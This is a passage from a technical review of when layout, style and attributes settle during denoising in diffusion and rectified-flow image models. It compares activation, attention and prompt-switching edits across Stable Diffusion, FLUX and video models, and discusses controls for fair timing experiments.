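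They tested this on 5,000 new prompts, predicting an outline for each object named in the prompt that appeared in the picture. With bottleneck activations from the first step, the average IoU was about 0.26. The sampler has not yet removed any noise then, and the predicted clean image contains nothing recognisable.

For a single outline, an IoU of 0.26 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.41, so the predicted layout is rough. The bottleneck grid has only 8 × 8 positions, each covering 64 × 64 pixels of the picture, and the block after it gave more accurate outlines. The scores levelled off by $t = 0.5$, partly because of the labels, which Tinaz and colleagues say are often less accurate than the late predictions. But the predictions became more specific. At the last step, the predicted outline of one church left out its doors and windows, probably because other concepts had become active there.

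Some of the overlap at the first step must come from the usual positions of things, such as sky at the top of a landscape. In a related experiment in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an object detector to predict from the starting noise alone where a sports ball would appear in the finished picture. Its average precision, a standard detection score from 0 to 1, was 0.325. When they shuffled the labels so that each noise came with the positions from a different picture, the score was still 0.201, which shows how much usual positions can matter. The difference between the two scores reflects information in the noise itself.

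### Readable but not yet fixed

Tinaz and colleagues' edits could still move most objects to a different part of the picture after the first step, so the layout is not yet decided at that step, even though it can already be predicted.

Both studies used deterministic samplers, so without intervention the prompt and starting noise determine the whole image. The full layout is therefore predictable in principle at the first step. The IoU of 0.26 measures how much of that layout a simple method can extract from the activations, not how easily an edit could change it.

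In the Gaussian solution under DDIM, each component's final value is exactly predictable at every step, but the effect of an edit still depends strongly on the step. An edit as large as the noise moves the coarse component about 70 times further at a noise level of 10 than at 0.1.

Ban and colleagues found something similar in a real model. Some starting noises contain a patch that tends to attract any kind of object. They took noises with such a patch on the left and asked for an object "on the right side".

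| Patch in the starting noise | Object on the right, as requested | Object on the left | Objects on both sides | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the right | 63.5% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 23.9% |
| On the left | 35.0% | 32.5% | 8.8% | 23.7% |
| Several, spread out | 25.0% | 10.0% | 11.3% | 53.7% |

When the patch and the prompt disagreed, each determined the position about equally often. The position was therefore partly predictable from the noise, but a few words in the prompt could still change it.

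### Editing one region or the whole picture

Tinaz and colleagues made two kinds of edit, both in the bottleneck. A local edit is meant to place an object in one quarter of the picture. They look up all the concepts whose entries include the object, a set $C_o$, and change the block's output at position $(i,j)$ from $\Delta[i,j]$ to

$$\tilde\Delta[i,j] = \begin{cases}\Delta[i,j] + \beta_{ij}\displaystyle\sum_{c\in C_o} f_c & \text{inside the target quarter}\\[2mm] \Delta[i,j] - \displaystyle\sum_{c\in C_o} f_c & \text{outside it}\end{cases}$$

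The strength $\beta_{ij}$ is a chosen number $\beta$ multiplied by the length of the vector $z$ at that position. The method adds concept vectors to the original activations because replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstruction would lose a lot of information. The bottleneck autoencoders for predictions made with the prompt account for only 50% to 63% of the variance.

The stated aim is to raise the object's concepts to $\beta$ inside the target quarter and set them to zero elsewhere. But outside the target, the formula subtracts a fixed amount rather than however much of each concept is present, so the concepts may not reach zero. Increasing $\beta$ therefore adds more of the object to the target quarter without removing more of it from its old place.

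A global edit is meant to change style. It adds one concept vector at every position:

$$\tilde\Delta[i,j] = \Delta[i,j] + \tilde\beta_{ij}\,f_c$$

Here $\tilde\beta_{ij}$ divides a total strength $\beta$ among the positions in proportion to the length of $z$, so the values of $\beta$ for local and global edits are on different scales.

| Window | Range of $t$ | Noise levels | Local strength $\beta$ | Global strength $\beta$ |
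|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0 to 0.6 | 14.6 to 2.3 | 4,000 | 8 |
| Middle | 0.6 to 0.2 | 2.3 to 0.6 | 400 | 10 |
| Final | 0.2 to 0 | below 0.6 | 1,000 | 10 |

The noise levels are again calculated assuming Stable Diffusion's standard schedule. Edits in the early window use concepts from the autoencoder trained at $t = 1.0$, edits in the middle window use those from $t = 0.5$, and edits in the final window use those from $t = 0.0$.

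### Results in the three windows

For the local edits, Tinaz and colleagues used ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, and tried to place each one in each of the four quarters of the picture. They counted an edit as successful if a segmentation model located the object's centre in the intended quarter. For the global edits, they tested concepts for a cartoon look, sea and sand, and paintings on 1,000 prompts. They counted these edits as successful if the edited picture had a higher CLIP similarity to the concept's words than the original picture did.

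| Window | Object in the intended quarter | Closer to the intended style | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(The paper's text swaps the early and final style figures, but the results for the individual concepts match the ones given here.)

In the early window, Tinaz and colleagues moved the objects to where they wanted them, and other things in the picture, such as a flower, stayed. The global edits rearranged the whole picture but gave it no particular style, and for the cartoon concept this was true at every strength they tried.

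In the middle window, the global edits successfully gave pictures a cartoon look or a sandy texture while their objects stayed in place, and a stronger edit had a stronger effect. The local edits distorted the picture without moving the objects. One edit was meant to move a large book to the top left, where there was a tea cup. The book stayed where it was and the tea cup turned into another book.

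In the final window, both kinds of edit altered only small details and texture. The global edits produced an average LPIPS change of 0.114, about a sixth of the early-window average.

The chance success rate for local edits is 25%. If all four targets used the same starting picture, an edit with no effect would score exactly 25%, because the object would already be in one of the four quarters. A score of 35% would then mean that the middle edits had some effect. A second book could raise the score by pulling the measured centre towards the target, even though the first book never moved.

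The style measure is more lenient, because any rise in similarity counts as a success. A random edit would raise the similarity about half the time, so the 58% success rate of the early edit for sea and sand is barely better than chance. The 78% in the final window is also weak evidence of a new style, since the average rise was only 0.006 and the pictures hardly changed.

### When the style is decided

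The comparison between early and middle style edits favours the middle window, which weakens the evidence that style forms after layout. Tinaz and colleagues chose their three style concepts at $t = 0.5$, partly by looking at the pictures that activated them most. For the other two windows, they took the concepts with the most similar words in the dictionary. Those words are names of objects, which are a poor guide to whether a concept stands for a cartoon look. The early dictionary is also less precise, scoring 0.588 for how closely the words in each entry belong together, compared with 0.639 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.664 at the end.

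Changing the prompt partway through a run leads to a different conclusion. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) start with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person". At a chosen step they add a concept, such as "old", and keep the new prompt until the end. They then use a vision-language model to check whether the concept appears in the finished picture. They repeat this from 100 starting noises for each step, leaving out noises that produce the concept even with the neutral prompt. A concept counts as locked once adding it to the prompt no longer changes the result.

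Tests covered about 800 combinations of concept and setting on five models, including Stable Diffusion 2.1. Style, season, weather, time of day and colour had to enter the prompt early. Age and gender typically became fixed around the middle of the run, and accessories later still. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding an accessory worked half the time at $0.46T$ and 70% of the time at $0.58T$. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to enter earlier than common ones, such as a cat in a living room.

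When a prompt changes the style, the change has to start early, but in Tinaz and colleagues' experiments an early edit failed to set the style. Part of the explanation is that a prompt changed early stays in effect through the middle and final steps, whereas their early edit stops at $t = 0.6$. A style may need to be introduced early and then maintained.

The remaining case is edits confined to the middle window, which Tinaz and colleagues found successful 93% of the time. The two studies probably use different criteria for success. A slightly sandy texture can raise CLIP similarity a little, but it is unlikely to make a vision-language model classify the picture as a painting. "Style" also covers properties that form at different times. By the Gaussian account, a painting's overall palette should settle early because it is coarse, while its brushwork should settle late because it is fine.

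For someone who wants to edit a picture by changing the prompt, an earlier switch gives a stronger edit but changes more of everything else. Sammani and colleagues measured this on 1,760 edited pictures:

| Success rate at the chosen step | Similarity to the original picture | Match with the intended change |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.20 |

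Both measures come from CLIP, and higher is better. Sammani and colleagues recommend switching at a step where the success rate is between 50% and 70%.

### Settled layout or an unsuitable edit

The local edits at the middle steps may have failed because the layout was already settled, or because this particular edit could not change it. Tinaz and colleagues favour the first explanation. Their layout predictions stop improving at about the same time, which fits that explanation, but their experiment does not rule out the second.

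The strength setting $\beta$ for the middle window was a tenth of the early one, but the edit was not necessarily ten times weaker, because $\beta$ multiplies vectors from a different autoencoder in each window. The middle edits were also strong enough to distort the picture. Tinaz and colleagues report results over a range of strengths only for the cartoon concept, so it is unclear whether another setting would have moved the objects. A fair comparison of steps needs edits of matched strength.

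The tea cup suggests another problem. Moving an object requires removing it from one place and adding it in another, and the formula for local edits is much better suited to adding. Removal may also have to happen earlier in the run. Sammani and colleagues found that removing a concept from the prompt partway through generally stopped working considerably earlier than adding one did. They consider the removal measure less reliable, partly because a run that starts with the concept in the prompt is steered towards it from the beginning. Earlier steps have likewise steered the run towards an object that is already forming, which makes it harder to move.

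Tinaz and colleagues suggest that some of the original information bypasses their edit through the skip connections and the prediction without the prompt. The skip connections are a plausible route, but the second route is less convincing because guidance amplifies an edit that changes only the prediction with the prompt.

In other edits, control over position declines gradually. *Drag Your Noise* (2024) also edits bottleneck features, but optimises them to drag a point in the picture. In one example with 50 steps, where step 50 is pure noise, starting the edit at step 45 shrank a whole object. Starting at step 35 shrank only its outer ring, and starting at step 30 changed only the area around the dragged points. In Raza and Subhan's tests of DragDiffusion, points dragged at step 20 of 50, in the centre of Tinaz and colleagues' middle window, ended up only 17% further from their targets than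 points dragged at step 35. However, dragging the tip of an ear is a smaller change than moving a whole dog across the picture.

Whether a property is "settled" therefore depends on the edit. In the earlier example with two possible outcomes, −1 and 1, at a noise level of 0.3, a push of the same size as the noise changes the outcome of 0.5% of runs. A push of 2, nearly seven times the noise, would change almost every run that was heading for −1, but a real network might produce a distorted picture from such an unfamiliar input. In practice, a layout is settled when every edit strong enough to change it also ruins the picture, and nobody has shown this for the middle window.

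Some edits fail even when they start at the first step. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) studied the direction from which a camera views two spheres. The centres of both spheres stay at the same pixels as the camera moves, so the direction cannot be inferred from their positions in the picture. Linear probes still recovered the direction to within a few degrees in all eight models tested. In PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, the direction corresponds to a position on a two-dimensional plane in the activations.

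Ding then tried to rotate the view by setting that position to a new direction at every denoising step, in 11 consecutive blocks. The objects changed but the view did not rotate, and steering with a probe's gradient also failed. The edits were not too late, but the starting noise may have hindered them because it came from inverting a picture with the original view. Ding's explanation is that the plane describes the two objects, so changing it alters them but not the camera.

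High probe scores can therefore mislead someone looking for a feature to edit. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether the directions a probe uses stay the same when the visual style of the pictures changes. Passing this test would still not show that the network uses those directions.

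## Transformer models and models with few steps

Most timing results so far come from U-Nets that take 15 to 1,000 steps. Newer image models mostly use transformers, and some need only four steps. In the newer models that researchers have tested, late edits still do less than early ones. But most of these tests change how the network uses the prompt, so they are weak evidence about late edits to the image itself.

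### What replaces the U-Net

FLUX.1, a family of models from Black Forest Labs, shows the main changes. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes how it works. The network divides the compressed image into patches and represents each patch by a token, a list of 3,072 numbers. A 512-pixel image has 1,024 image tokens, and the prompt has 512 text tokens. The first 19 blocks, called double-stream blocks, use separate weights for the two kinds of token but process them together in a joint attention layer, where every token can draw on every other. The remaining 38 blocks use the same weights for both. FLUX.2 also processes text and image tokens in one attention operation, according to *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026).

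None of these blocks shrinks the image. The image tokens hold 3.1 million numbers after every block, 96 times as many as the bottleneck map of the face model described earlier holds, so there is no obvious small map to edit. The text tokens also change from block to block as they take in information from the image.

FLUX.1, like Stable Diffusion 3.5, uses rectified flow, so $x_t$ is $1-t$ parts image and $t$ parts noise. The network learns the direction of the straight line between the two. An update from $t$ to a smaller value $t'$ is

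$$x_{t'} = \frac{t'}{t}\,x_t + \left(1-\frac{t'}{t}\right)P_t$$

The sampler therefore moves part of the way from the noisy image towards the predicted clean image, but its path still bends whenever the prediction changes.

Dividing $x_t$ by $1-t$ turns the rectified flow equation into the same differential equation as DDIM, with $\sigma = t/(1-t)$. The Gaussian solution therefore still holds at each noise level. In theory, rectified flow changes how quickly sampling passes through the noise levels, but not the noise level at which a layout settles.

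Straighter paths allow longer steps, so the model needs fewer of them. FLUX.1 schnell further reduces the number to four through distillation, a second round of training that teaches a model to produce in a few steps what a slower model produces in many.

### Suppressing a cat in one half of the run

Mazur and colleagues tested timing in FLUX.1 schnell by suppressing the features that stand for a cat. They found these features with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders. Instead of reconstructing activations, a transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer (the part of a block that processes each token separately) and predicts the layer's output:

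$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ holds the strengths of 49,152 features, and a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero. The transcoder first rescales $x$ according to the timestep, much as the autoencoder TIDE does. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for the image tokens and one for the text tokens in each of the first 16 blocks.

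To interpret the features, they ran 100,000 prompts through the model and recorded which ones activated each feature most strongly. They inspected about 2,000 features and also compared prompts with and without a given concept. They then picked an image feature, such as one for a cat's eyes, and calculated how much each earlier feature contributed to it, which produced a graph of connected features. They grouped features in the graph that respond to the same words, usually two to six per group.

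The timing test used 12 prompts about cats with three seeds each. The edit multiplied the strength of the text features for "cat" by −30 in either the first two steps or the last two. This pushes 30 times as hard in the opposite direction instead of just switching the features off. Annotators compared each picture with the unedited version without knowing which edit it had received. The cat disappeared from 26 of 36 pictures (72.2%) after early suppression and from none after late suppression. With only 36 pictures, the late result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

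Style followed the same pattern. For the prompt "A cat, watercolor painting", suppressing the watercolour features early removed the style, while suppressing them late left the picture looking identical. Mazur and colleagues show this for only one prompt and do not measure how often it happens.

### Why early suppression also removed the style

Tinaz and colleagues found that the middle steps were best for changing style in Stable Diffusion 1.4. This may not conflict with the watercolour example, because half of a four-step run covers a very wide range of noise levels.

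| Step | Noise level | Weight of $P_t$ in the next image | Contribution from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | pure noise to 3 | 25% | 90% |
| Second | 3 to 1 | 33% | 29% |
| Third | 1 to 0.33 | 50% | 11% |
| Fourth | 0.33 to 0 | 100% | 5% |

The weights follow from the update formula. The last column gives the average share of the contributions to 20 image features that came from the text side of the network, measured at the start of each step.

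The first two steps cover all of Choi and colleagues' coarse and content stages. They also cover Tinaz and colleagues' early window and more than half of their middle window, which ran from a noise level of 2.3 to 0.6. The models use different autoencoders, so their noise levels are only roughly comparable. Still, a style that forms in the middle of a 50-step run could easily form in the first half of this one.

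The two experiments also differed in that Mazur and colleagues removed a style, while Tinaz and colleagues added one. Other tests in FLUX.1 schnell, with edits at every step, show how much this matters. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in only one. A cat appeared in 36% of pictures when the edit also reversed a text feature that normally suppresses the cat features. Similarly, for prompts such as "a room without a cat", amplifying the features for emptiness left the cat out of 12.5% of pictures, compared with 8.75% without an edit, while suppressing the cat features left it out of all 80.

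An edit may therefore be able to remove a watercolour style only before the image tokens carry it, but still be able to add the style later. Testing this would require suppressing and amplifying the same features at each step separately.

The table also helps explain why the late edits failed. In the fourth step, the next image is $P_t$, so any change in the prediction reaches the finished picture in full. The cat remains because the prediction at that step depends mostly on the noisy image, which already contains a cat, and hardly at all on the text. Mazur and colleagues varied the timing only of edits to text features, so a late edit to the image tokens might still work. The text contribution falls from 90% in the first step to 29% in the second, which suggests that much of the early effect could come from the first step alone.

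They also measured text contributions in two models with more steps, but did not repeat the suppression test. In FLUX.1 dev, the figures at noise levels of 1 and 0.33 were within a percentage point of those for FLUX.1 schnell. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, the text still contributed 56% at a noise level of 1 and 36% at 0.33. If these shares predict how well text edits work, suppression should remain effective for longer in that model.

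### Changing the prompt in older and newer models

Sammani and colleagues changed prompts partway through a run and found the same order in all five of their models: scene properties came first, then age and gender, and usually accessories last. Concepts generally had to be added to the prompt earlier in the two rectified-flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 dev, than in the three older-style diffusion models.

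One of those three, PixArt-α, is a transformer. That suggests the difference has more to do with rectified flow than with the change from U-Nets to transformers, although the models also differ in their training data and text encoders.

The accessory results allow a numerical comparison of three models. Times run from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image), so a higher number means the accessory has to enter the prompt earlier.

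| Model | Added successfully half the time | Added successfully 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

In Stable Diffusion 3.5, accessories are the most flexible human attribute, and physical traits had to enter by 0.69 to succeed half the time. The gap between the two columns is also smaller for this model, at 0.09 instead of 0.12, so success depends more sharply on the exact step.

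Converting these times to noise levels could reverse the comparison. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, a time of 0.46 corresponds to a noise level of about 1.4 on the standard schedule. If 0.53 is the proportion of noise in the mixture for Stable Diffusion 3.5, it corresponds to a noise level of about 1.1, and the newer model would fix accessories slightly later.

But the newer model's sampler lowers that proportion unevenly. In Mazur and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium was still at a noise level of about 3 halfway through its 40 steps. If 0.53 means that 53% of the steps remain, the noise level on this schedule is about 3.4, and the newer model fixes accessories much earlier. Sammani and colleagues kept each model's own sampler and described evenly spaced times, which fits the second interpretation better.

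### Distorting attention in a video model

A video transformer also responded more to early changes. In *AttentionBender*, Cole and Grierson (2026) used the smallest version of Wan 2.1, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Unlike FLUX.1, it has separate cross-attention layers, which produce a map for each word of the prompt showing how strongly each part of each frame draws on that word. Cole and Grierson moved, rotated, resized, flipped, blurred or sharpened these maps before the network used them.

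The experiment used 4,560 videos, generated from five prompts and three seeds with 10 denoising steps each. Changes in the first three steps often altered the layout or made the scene incoherent, while changes in the last three usually had little effect beyond small artefacts. These effects were judged by looking at the videos, and no scores are given. The comparison covers only the first three and last three steps, so it does not show where the effect fades.

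The edits gave only rough control over layout. Moving the maps to the right moved the subject to the right, but often smeared it or broke it up. Enlarging them by 4% made a ship slightly bigger, while larger factors deformed it. Flipping them vertically rearranged recognisable parts of a horse rather than turning it upside down.

Editing the map for a single word often changed almost nothing, even when the word named the main subject. Editing six consecutive layers had the most effect when they were in the middle of the network, but editing all 30 layers had a much stronger effect. Cole and Grierson suggest that information about each word is also present elsewhere in the network, which would let the model compensate for a distorted map. As in the cat experiment, late changes may have failed because the model was no longer relying much on the prompt.

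### Where to edit without a bottleneck

Researchers have proposed several places in FLUX.1 that could do the job of h-space.

| Method | What it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| FluxSpace | Outputs of the joint attention layers, and the pooled prompt vector | From a chosen step onwards |
| SHIFT | Text tokens after each of the 19 double-stream blocks, and the pooled prompt vector | All, using a direction from the first step |
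| FreeControl | Attention queries in the last 25 layers | All, using queries from $t = 661$ |

The pooled prompt vector is a single summary of the prompt that the network combines with the timestep to rescale its activations.

Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024), in *FluxSpace*, come closest to Asyrp in what they try to do, which is to change one attribute and keep the rest of the picture. At each step they run an attention layer with the original prompt, with an editing prompt such as "eyeglasses" and with an empty prompt. If the last two outputs are $a_e$ and $a_\varnothing$, the editing direction is

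$$d = a_e - \frac{a_e\cdot a_\varnothing}{\|a_\varnothing\|^2}\,a_\varnothing$$

This removes the part of the output that the network would produce without a prompt, just as Haas and colleagues removed age from their direction for glasses. The edit adds a multiple of $d$ to the original output. For changes of style, the method also shifts the pooled prompt vector.

FluxSpace's example images show the familiar trade-off, in which starting the edit earlier in a 30-step run changes the picture more drastically but preserves less of the original. Edits that skipped only the first one or two steps were still fairly precise. Fifty people rated FluxSpace's edited faces 4.19 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.34 for the next best method. Part of this advantage probably comes from changing the picture less. In an automatic test on glasses, FluxSpace preserved the original picture best, but two of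 the four other methods matched the requested change more closely.

*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) edits the text tokens instead. It runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in one concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", and averages the difference between the resulting text tokens. Subtracting this direction from the tokens removes the concept, and adding it inserts the concept. The edit is applied to the tokens that a block outputs. A block adds an update to the tokens it receives, so editing only the update would leave the concept in the part that came from earlier blocks.

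One set of directions, computed at the first step, works for the whole run. Directions from the four-step model, FLUX.1 schnell, also work on the slower FLUX.1 dev. On a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector found 605 instances of nudity in the output of FLUX.1 dev. Steering with the model's own directions reduced this to 152, and steering with directions from FLUX.1 schnell reduced it to 156. Small objects were harder to remove. At the highest strength tested, hats still appeared in 48% of pictures, down from 90%.

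Text tokens can also control layout. Mazur and colleagues found features for "left" and "right" on the text side of FLUX.1 schnell, but no clear counterparts among the image features. For prompts that place a red object on the left, amplifying "right" and reversing "left" at a strength of 10 moved the object to the right half of the picture in 85% of cases. At a strength of 3 almost nothing moved, and at 30 most pictures became unrecognisable.

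In *FreeControl*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) copy the layout of an existing picture using attention queries, which determine what each token draws on from the others. They run the network once on the reference picture at $t = 661$, then insert the queries from that run into every step of generating a new picture. They chose 661 because it reproduced the layout best. In a noisy mixture, it corresponds to a noise level of about 2, within the content stage. Reading new queries at every step preserved slightly more of the reference picture but gave slightly worse image quality. Inserting queries into the early layers as well spoiled colour, lighting and texture.

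They also gave the network the reference picture without noise and changed only the timestep it received. A timestep near 0 transferred just the broad layout, while one near 661 also transferred contours and detailed shapes. The timestep here affects how the network processes a finished picture, not when the sampler applies the edit, so the result doesn't contradict the usual order even though it looks reversed.

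Another candidate is a small set of channels with unusually large activations. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) copied these activations from a run with one prompt into a run with another, which transferred particular attributes of the first picture to the second.

H-space was useful because a single direction could add a smile to many different faces while leaving most of each picture unchanged. FluxSpace preserves the picture but has to compute a new direction for each image and step. SHIFT can reuse its directions across prompts and steps, but it is not designed to preserve the background or layout of a particular picture.

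## Checking that a timing effect is real

The methods for FLUX.1 edit different variables at different strengths, so their timings are hard to compare. The same problem arises within single studies, where early and late edits often differ in size, direction or the number of steps that follow them. Any of these differences can make an attribute appear to form at a particular step.

### Changing only the window

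A fair comparison keeps the model, prompt, starting noise, guidance scale and editing direction the same and changes only the window. Each prompt and seed needs four kinds of run:

1. A run with no edit.
2. A run with the edit in each window.
3. A run with the edit at every step.
4. A run in each window with a random direction of the same size.

With a random sampler, every run also has to reuse the same random numbers.

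The run with no edit gives the success rate to expect by chance. The run with the edit at every step shows whether the edit can have any effect. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested the removal of attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of the network's attention. Sinks are strongest early in the run, so removing them then might have mattered most. With no edit, the average score for how well pictures matched their prompts was 0.3288. Removal during an early, middle or late fifth of the run changed the score by at most 0.0006, and removal throughout changed it by 0.0007. Without the result for removal throughout, a reader might conclude that the other steps had made up for each short removal.

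*ReState* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to study how to erase an object from a photograph in four denoising steps. The edited and unedited runs start from the same noisy image. At one step of the edited run, the method pushes the predicted clean image inside the object's outline towards background copied from elsewhere in the photograph, then lets the run finish. In SDXL-Turbo, a push at the first step moved the result 2.5% of the way from the original object to the real background, averaged over 163 photographs. A random push of the same size moved it −0.04%, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the push's size alone does not explain the effect of the directed push.

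A random direction is a weak control. In *Cross-Time Directional Selection in Diffusion Sampling*, Naouali (2026) compared two kinds of small push at step 40 of about 50 in three transformer models. One was fresh random noise. The other started as random noise at step 5, and the sampler carried it forward to step 40. Both were the same size at step 40, and neither had any intended meaning. Naouali pushed pairs of runs in opposite directions and measured the angle between them. By the end of the run, this angle had shrunk to between 0.56 and 0.82 times its starting value for the fresh noise, but had grown to between 1.1 and 1.7 times for the noise carried forward from step 5.

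An editing direction could have a larger effect than random noise just because it resembles the changes that earlier steps produce. A direction for an unrelated attribute, found by the same method, is a stricter control than noise. If the method computes directions separately for each image, the control should come from the same image. When Naouali applied directions from other runs, they lost most of their advantage over fresh noise.

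### What counts as equal strength

Researchers can give the edit the same length in every window, or set its length to a fixed fraction of the size of the noise or of the features it changes. The same two windows can rank differently under these rules. The following example uses invented numbers for an edit that makes a car redder.

| Invented example | Early window | Late window |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of the feature vector | 100 | 20 |
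| Rise in redness per unit of edit length | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rise when the edit has length 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Rise when the edit is 10% of the feature length | 5 | 3 |

The late edit has three times the effect of the early one when both have the same length, but the early edit has more effect when each is the same fraction of the feature length at its step. The first comparison tests how sensitive the rest of the run is to an edit of a given length, and the second tests what an edit of ordinary size for that step can do. Both comparisons are valid, but neither alone shows when the car's colour forms.

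The choice of rule matters in real experiments too. In a small model trained on CIFAR-10, Sakamoto and Sakamoto added extra noise in proportion to the noise level at each step. The LPIPS change fell from 0.165 for the first window to 0.005 for the last. Some of this decline follows from the rule, because the extra noise becomes tiny as the noise level nears zero.

Testing several strengths in each window avoids depending on one rule and makes it possible to compare windows at the same amount of unwanted change. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) compares editing methods this way, with strengths of up to 1.5 standard deviations of the activations. *Frozen by the Mean* (2026) compares timings this way. Its method makes objects in generated videos move more, but can also change colour saturation. In a test on 96 prompts, editing steps 0 to 11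 added more motion than editing steps 12 to 29 for a similar change in saturation.

### Choosing the windows

Editing at a single step gives the most precise timing, but the edit may be too weak to have a visible effect. A longer window strengthens the effect but makes its timing less precise. Lee and colleagues also tested an older way to erase objects, which stops the network from using the object's features. They measured how closely the pixels matched the real background in decibels, where a higher value means a closer match.

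| Edited steps in a 50-step run | Noise levels | Match with the real background |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 13.1 to 6.2 | 11.6 |
| Last 8 | 0.44 to 0.04 | 12.5 |
| Last 38 | 3.95 to 0.04 | 17.2 |
| All 50 | 13.1 to 0.04 | 17.9 |

Most of the improvement required editing both the two short windows and the steps between them. Someone who tested only the two windows would conclude that late edits work slightly better and that neither window works well.

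The effects of separate windows also may not add up to the effect of the full edit. In another test in *Frozen by the Mean*, with 63 prompts, editing steps 0 to 2 produced 77% of the motion gained by editing steps 0 to 11. Editing steps 3 to 11 produced 37%, so the two parts add up to 114%. Leaving out only step 0 reduced the gain to 37.5%, which suggests that step 0 matters a great deal, but the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from slightly below zero to about 80%. Testing each window alone, and then the full edit without that window, helps detect such overlaps.

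Windows with equal numbers of steps can cover very different ranges of noise. On Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, equal thirds like those Li and colleagues compared cover noise levels from 14.6 to 2.9, 2.9 to 0.9, and 0.9 to 0. Repeating a test with differently spaced steps shows whether the effect depends on the noise level or the step number. If it depends on the noise level, it should occur at the same noise level as before, but at a different step number.

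The measured timing can also depend on whether an edit adds or removes a feature. In the prompt-switching tests, removing a concept stopped working earlier in the run than adding one. A study that adds cats and one that removes them could therefore produce different estimates of when the presence of a cat is settled. The simplest check is to try both edits in the same windows and measure whether a cat is present each time.

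### Measuring the result

| Measure | Useful for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | Detecting any change | A small shift of the whole picture gives a large score |
| LPIPS | Estimating how different two pictures look | Grain and a new object can give the same score |
| Object masks | Checking position and shape | A second copy of the object moves the measured centre |
| Attribute classifier | Checking a named property, such as age | Details too fine to notice can change its answer |

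These measures can give very different results. When Sakamoto and Sakamoto tried to steer CIFAR-10 runs towards "airplane", steering inside their sensitive band and steering outside it changed the pictures by almost the same amount, with LPIPS scores of 0.600 and 0.592. LPIPS alone would therefore have shown no timing effect, even though only steering inside the band reliably produced the target class.

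Pixel distance can also miss differences. Naouali pushed finished images from one of the models, using either directions carried forward from step 5 or fresh noise. Both changed the pixels by almost the same amount, but the directions from step 5 changed the features extracted by an image-recognition network about 26% more.

A claim about an attribute needs a measure of that attribute, and LPIPS or a similar score to measure changes in everything that should have stayed the same. If a classifier guided the edit, a different classifier or a group of people should judge the result.

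### A late peak in Stable Diffusion 3.5

Sakamoto and Sakamoto also compared windows in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by disturbing the noisy image during two neighbouring steps at a time, using one prompt and one seed. Their theory concerns projection caustics, places where a noisy image is equally close to several possible images. The table converts their timesteps to noise levels.

| Steps disturbed | Noise levels | Pixel distance | LPIPS |
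|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | pure noise, 76 | 207.7 | 0.187 |
| 2–3 | 37, 24 | 138.0 | 0.113 |
| 3–4 | 24, 17 | 73.1 | 0.084 |
| 4–5 | 17, 13 | 91.0 | 0.086 |
| 9–10 | 6.0, 5.1 | 43.3 | 0.075 |
| 10–11 | 5.1, 4.4 | 39.5 | 0.070 |
| 23–24 | 0.53, 0.39 | 34.3 | 0.117 |
| 25–26 | 0.25, 0.12 | 40.2 | 0.196 |

Editing in the earliest window changed the pixels by far the most, but editing in the latest window gave the highest LPIPS score. The paper concludes that the composition is sensitive early in denoising and the appearance is sensitive late. Three longer windows gave the same order for LPIPS, with 0.669 for steps 0 to 3, 0.698 for steps 15 to 18 and 0.708 for steps 23 to 26.

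The evidence for the late peak is weak. Its LPIPS score is only 5% higher than that of the earliest window, and other differences in the table look at least partly random. For example, disturbing steps 3 and 4 changed the pixels less than disturbing either steps 2 and 3 or steps 4 and 5. The two-step windows also leave out noise levels between 4.4 and 0.53, where much of the picture's content probably forms. The comparison is uneven too, because the last window spans 89 of the 1,000 timesteps and the first spans only 13. Finally, a disturbance just before the end may leave grain that the few remaining steps cannot remove, which would raise the LPIPS score without changing what the picture shows.

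Results from a larger follow-up by Sakamoto and Sakamoto, with six prompts and five seeds per prompt, mostly suggest the opposite. They compared each window's effect with the instability of the sampler's direction in that window. In this model, that instability rises towards the end of the run. LPIPS tended to fall as instability rose for every prompt except the one for a mountain shaped like a sleeping lion.

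They describe the added noise in the follow-up as proportional to the noise level, but their formula also divides by the total noise level in the window, so every window receives the same total amount of added noise. Relative to the noise already present, a disturbance at $t = 0.2$ is about five times as strong as one at $t = 1$. The unstable windows mostly had less effect despite this advantage, which makes the result more convincing.

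### Content that bypasses the edit

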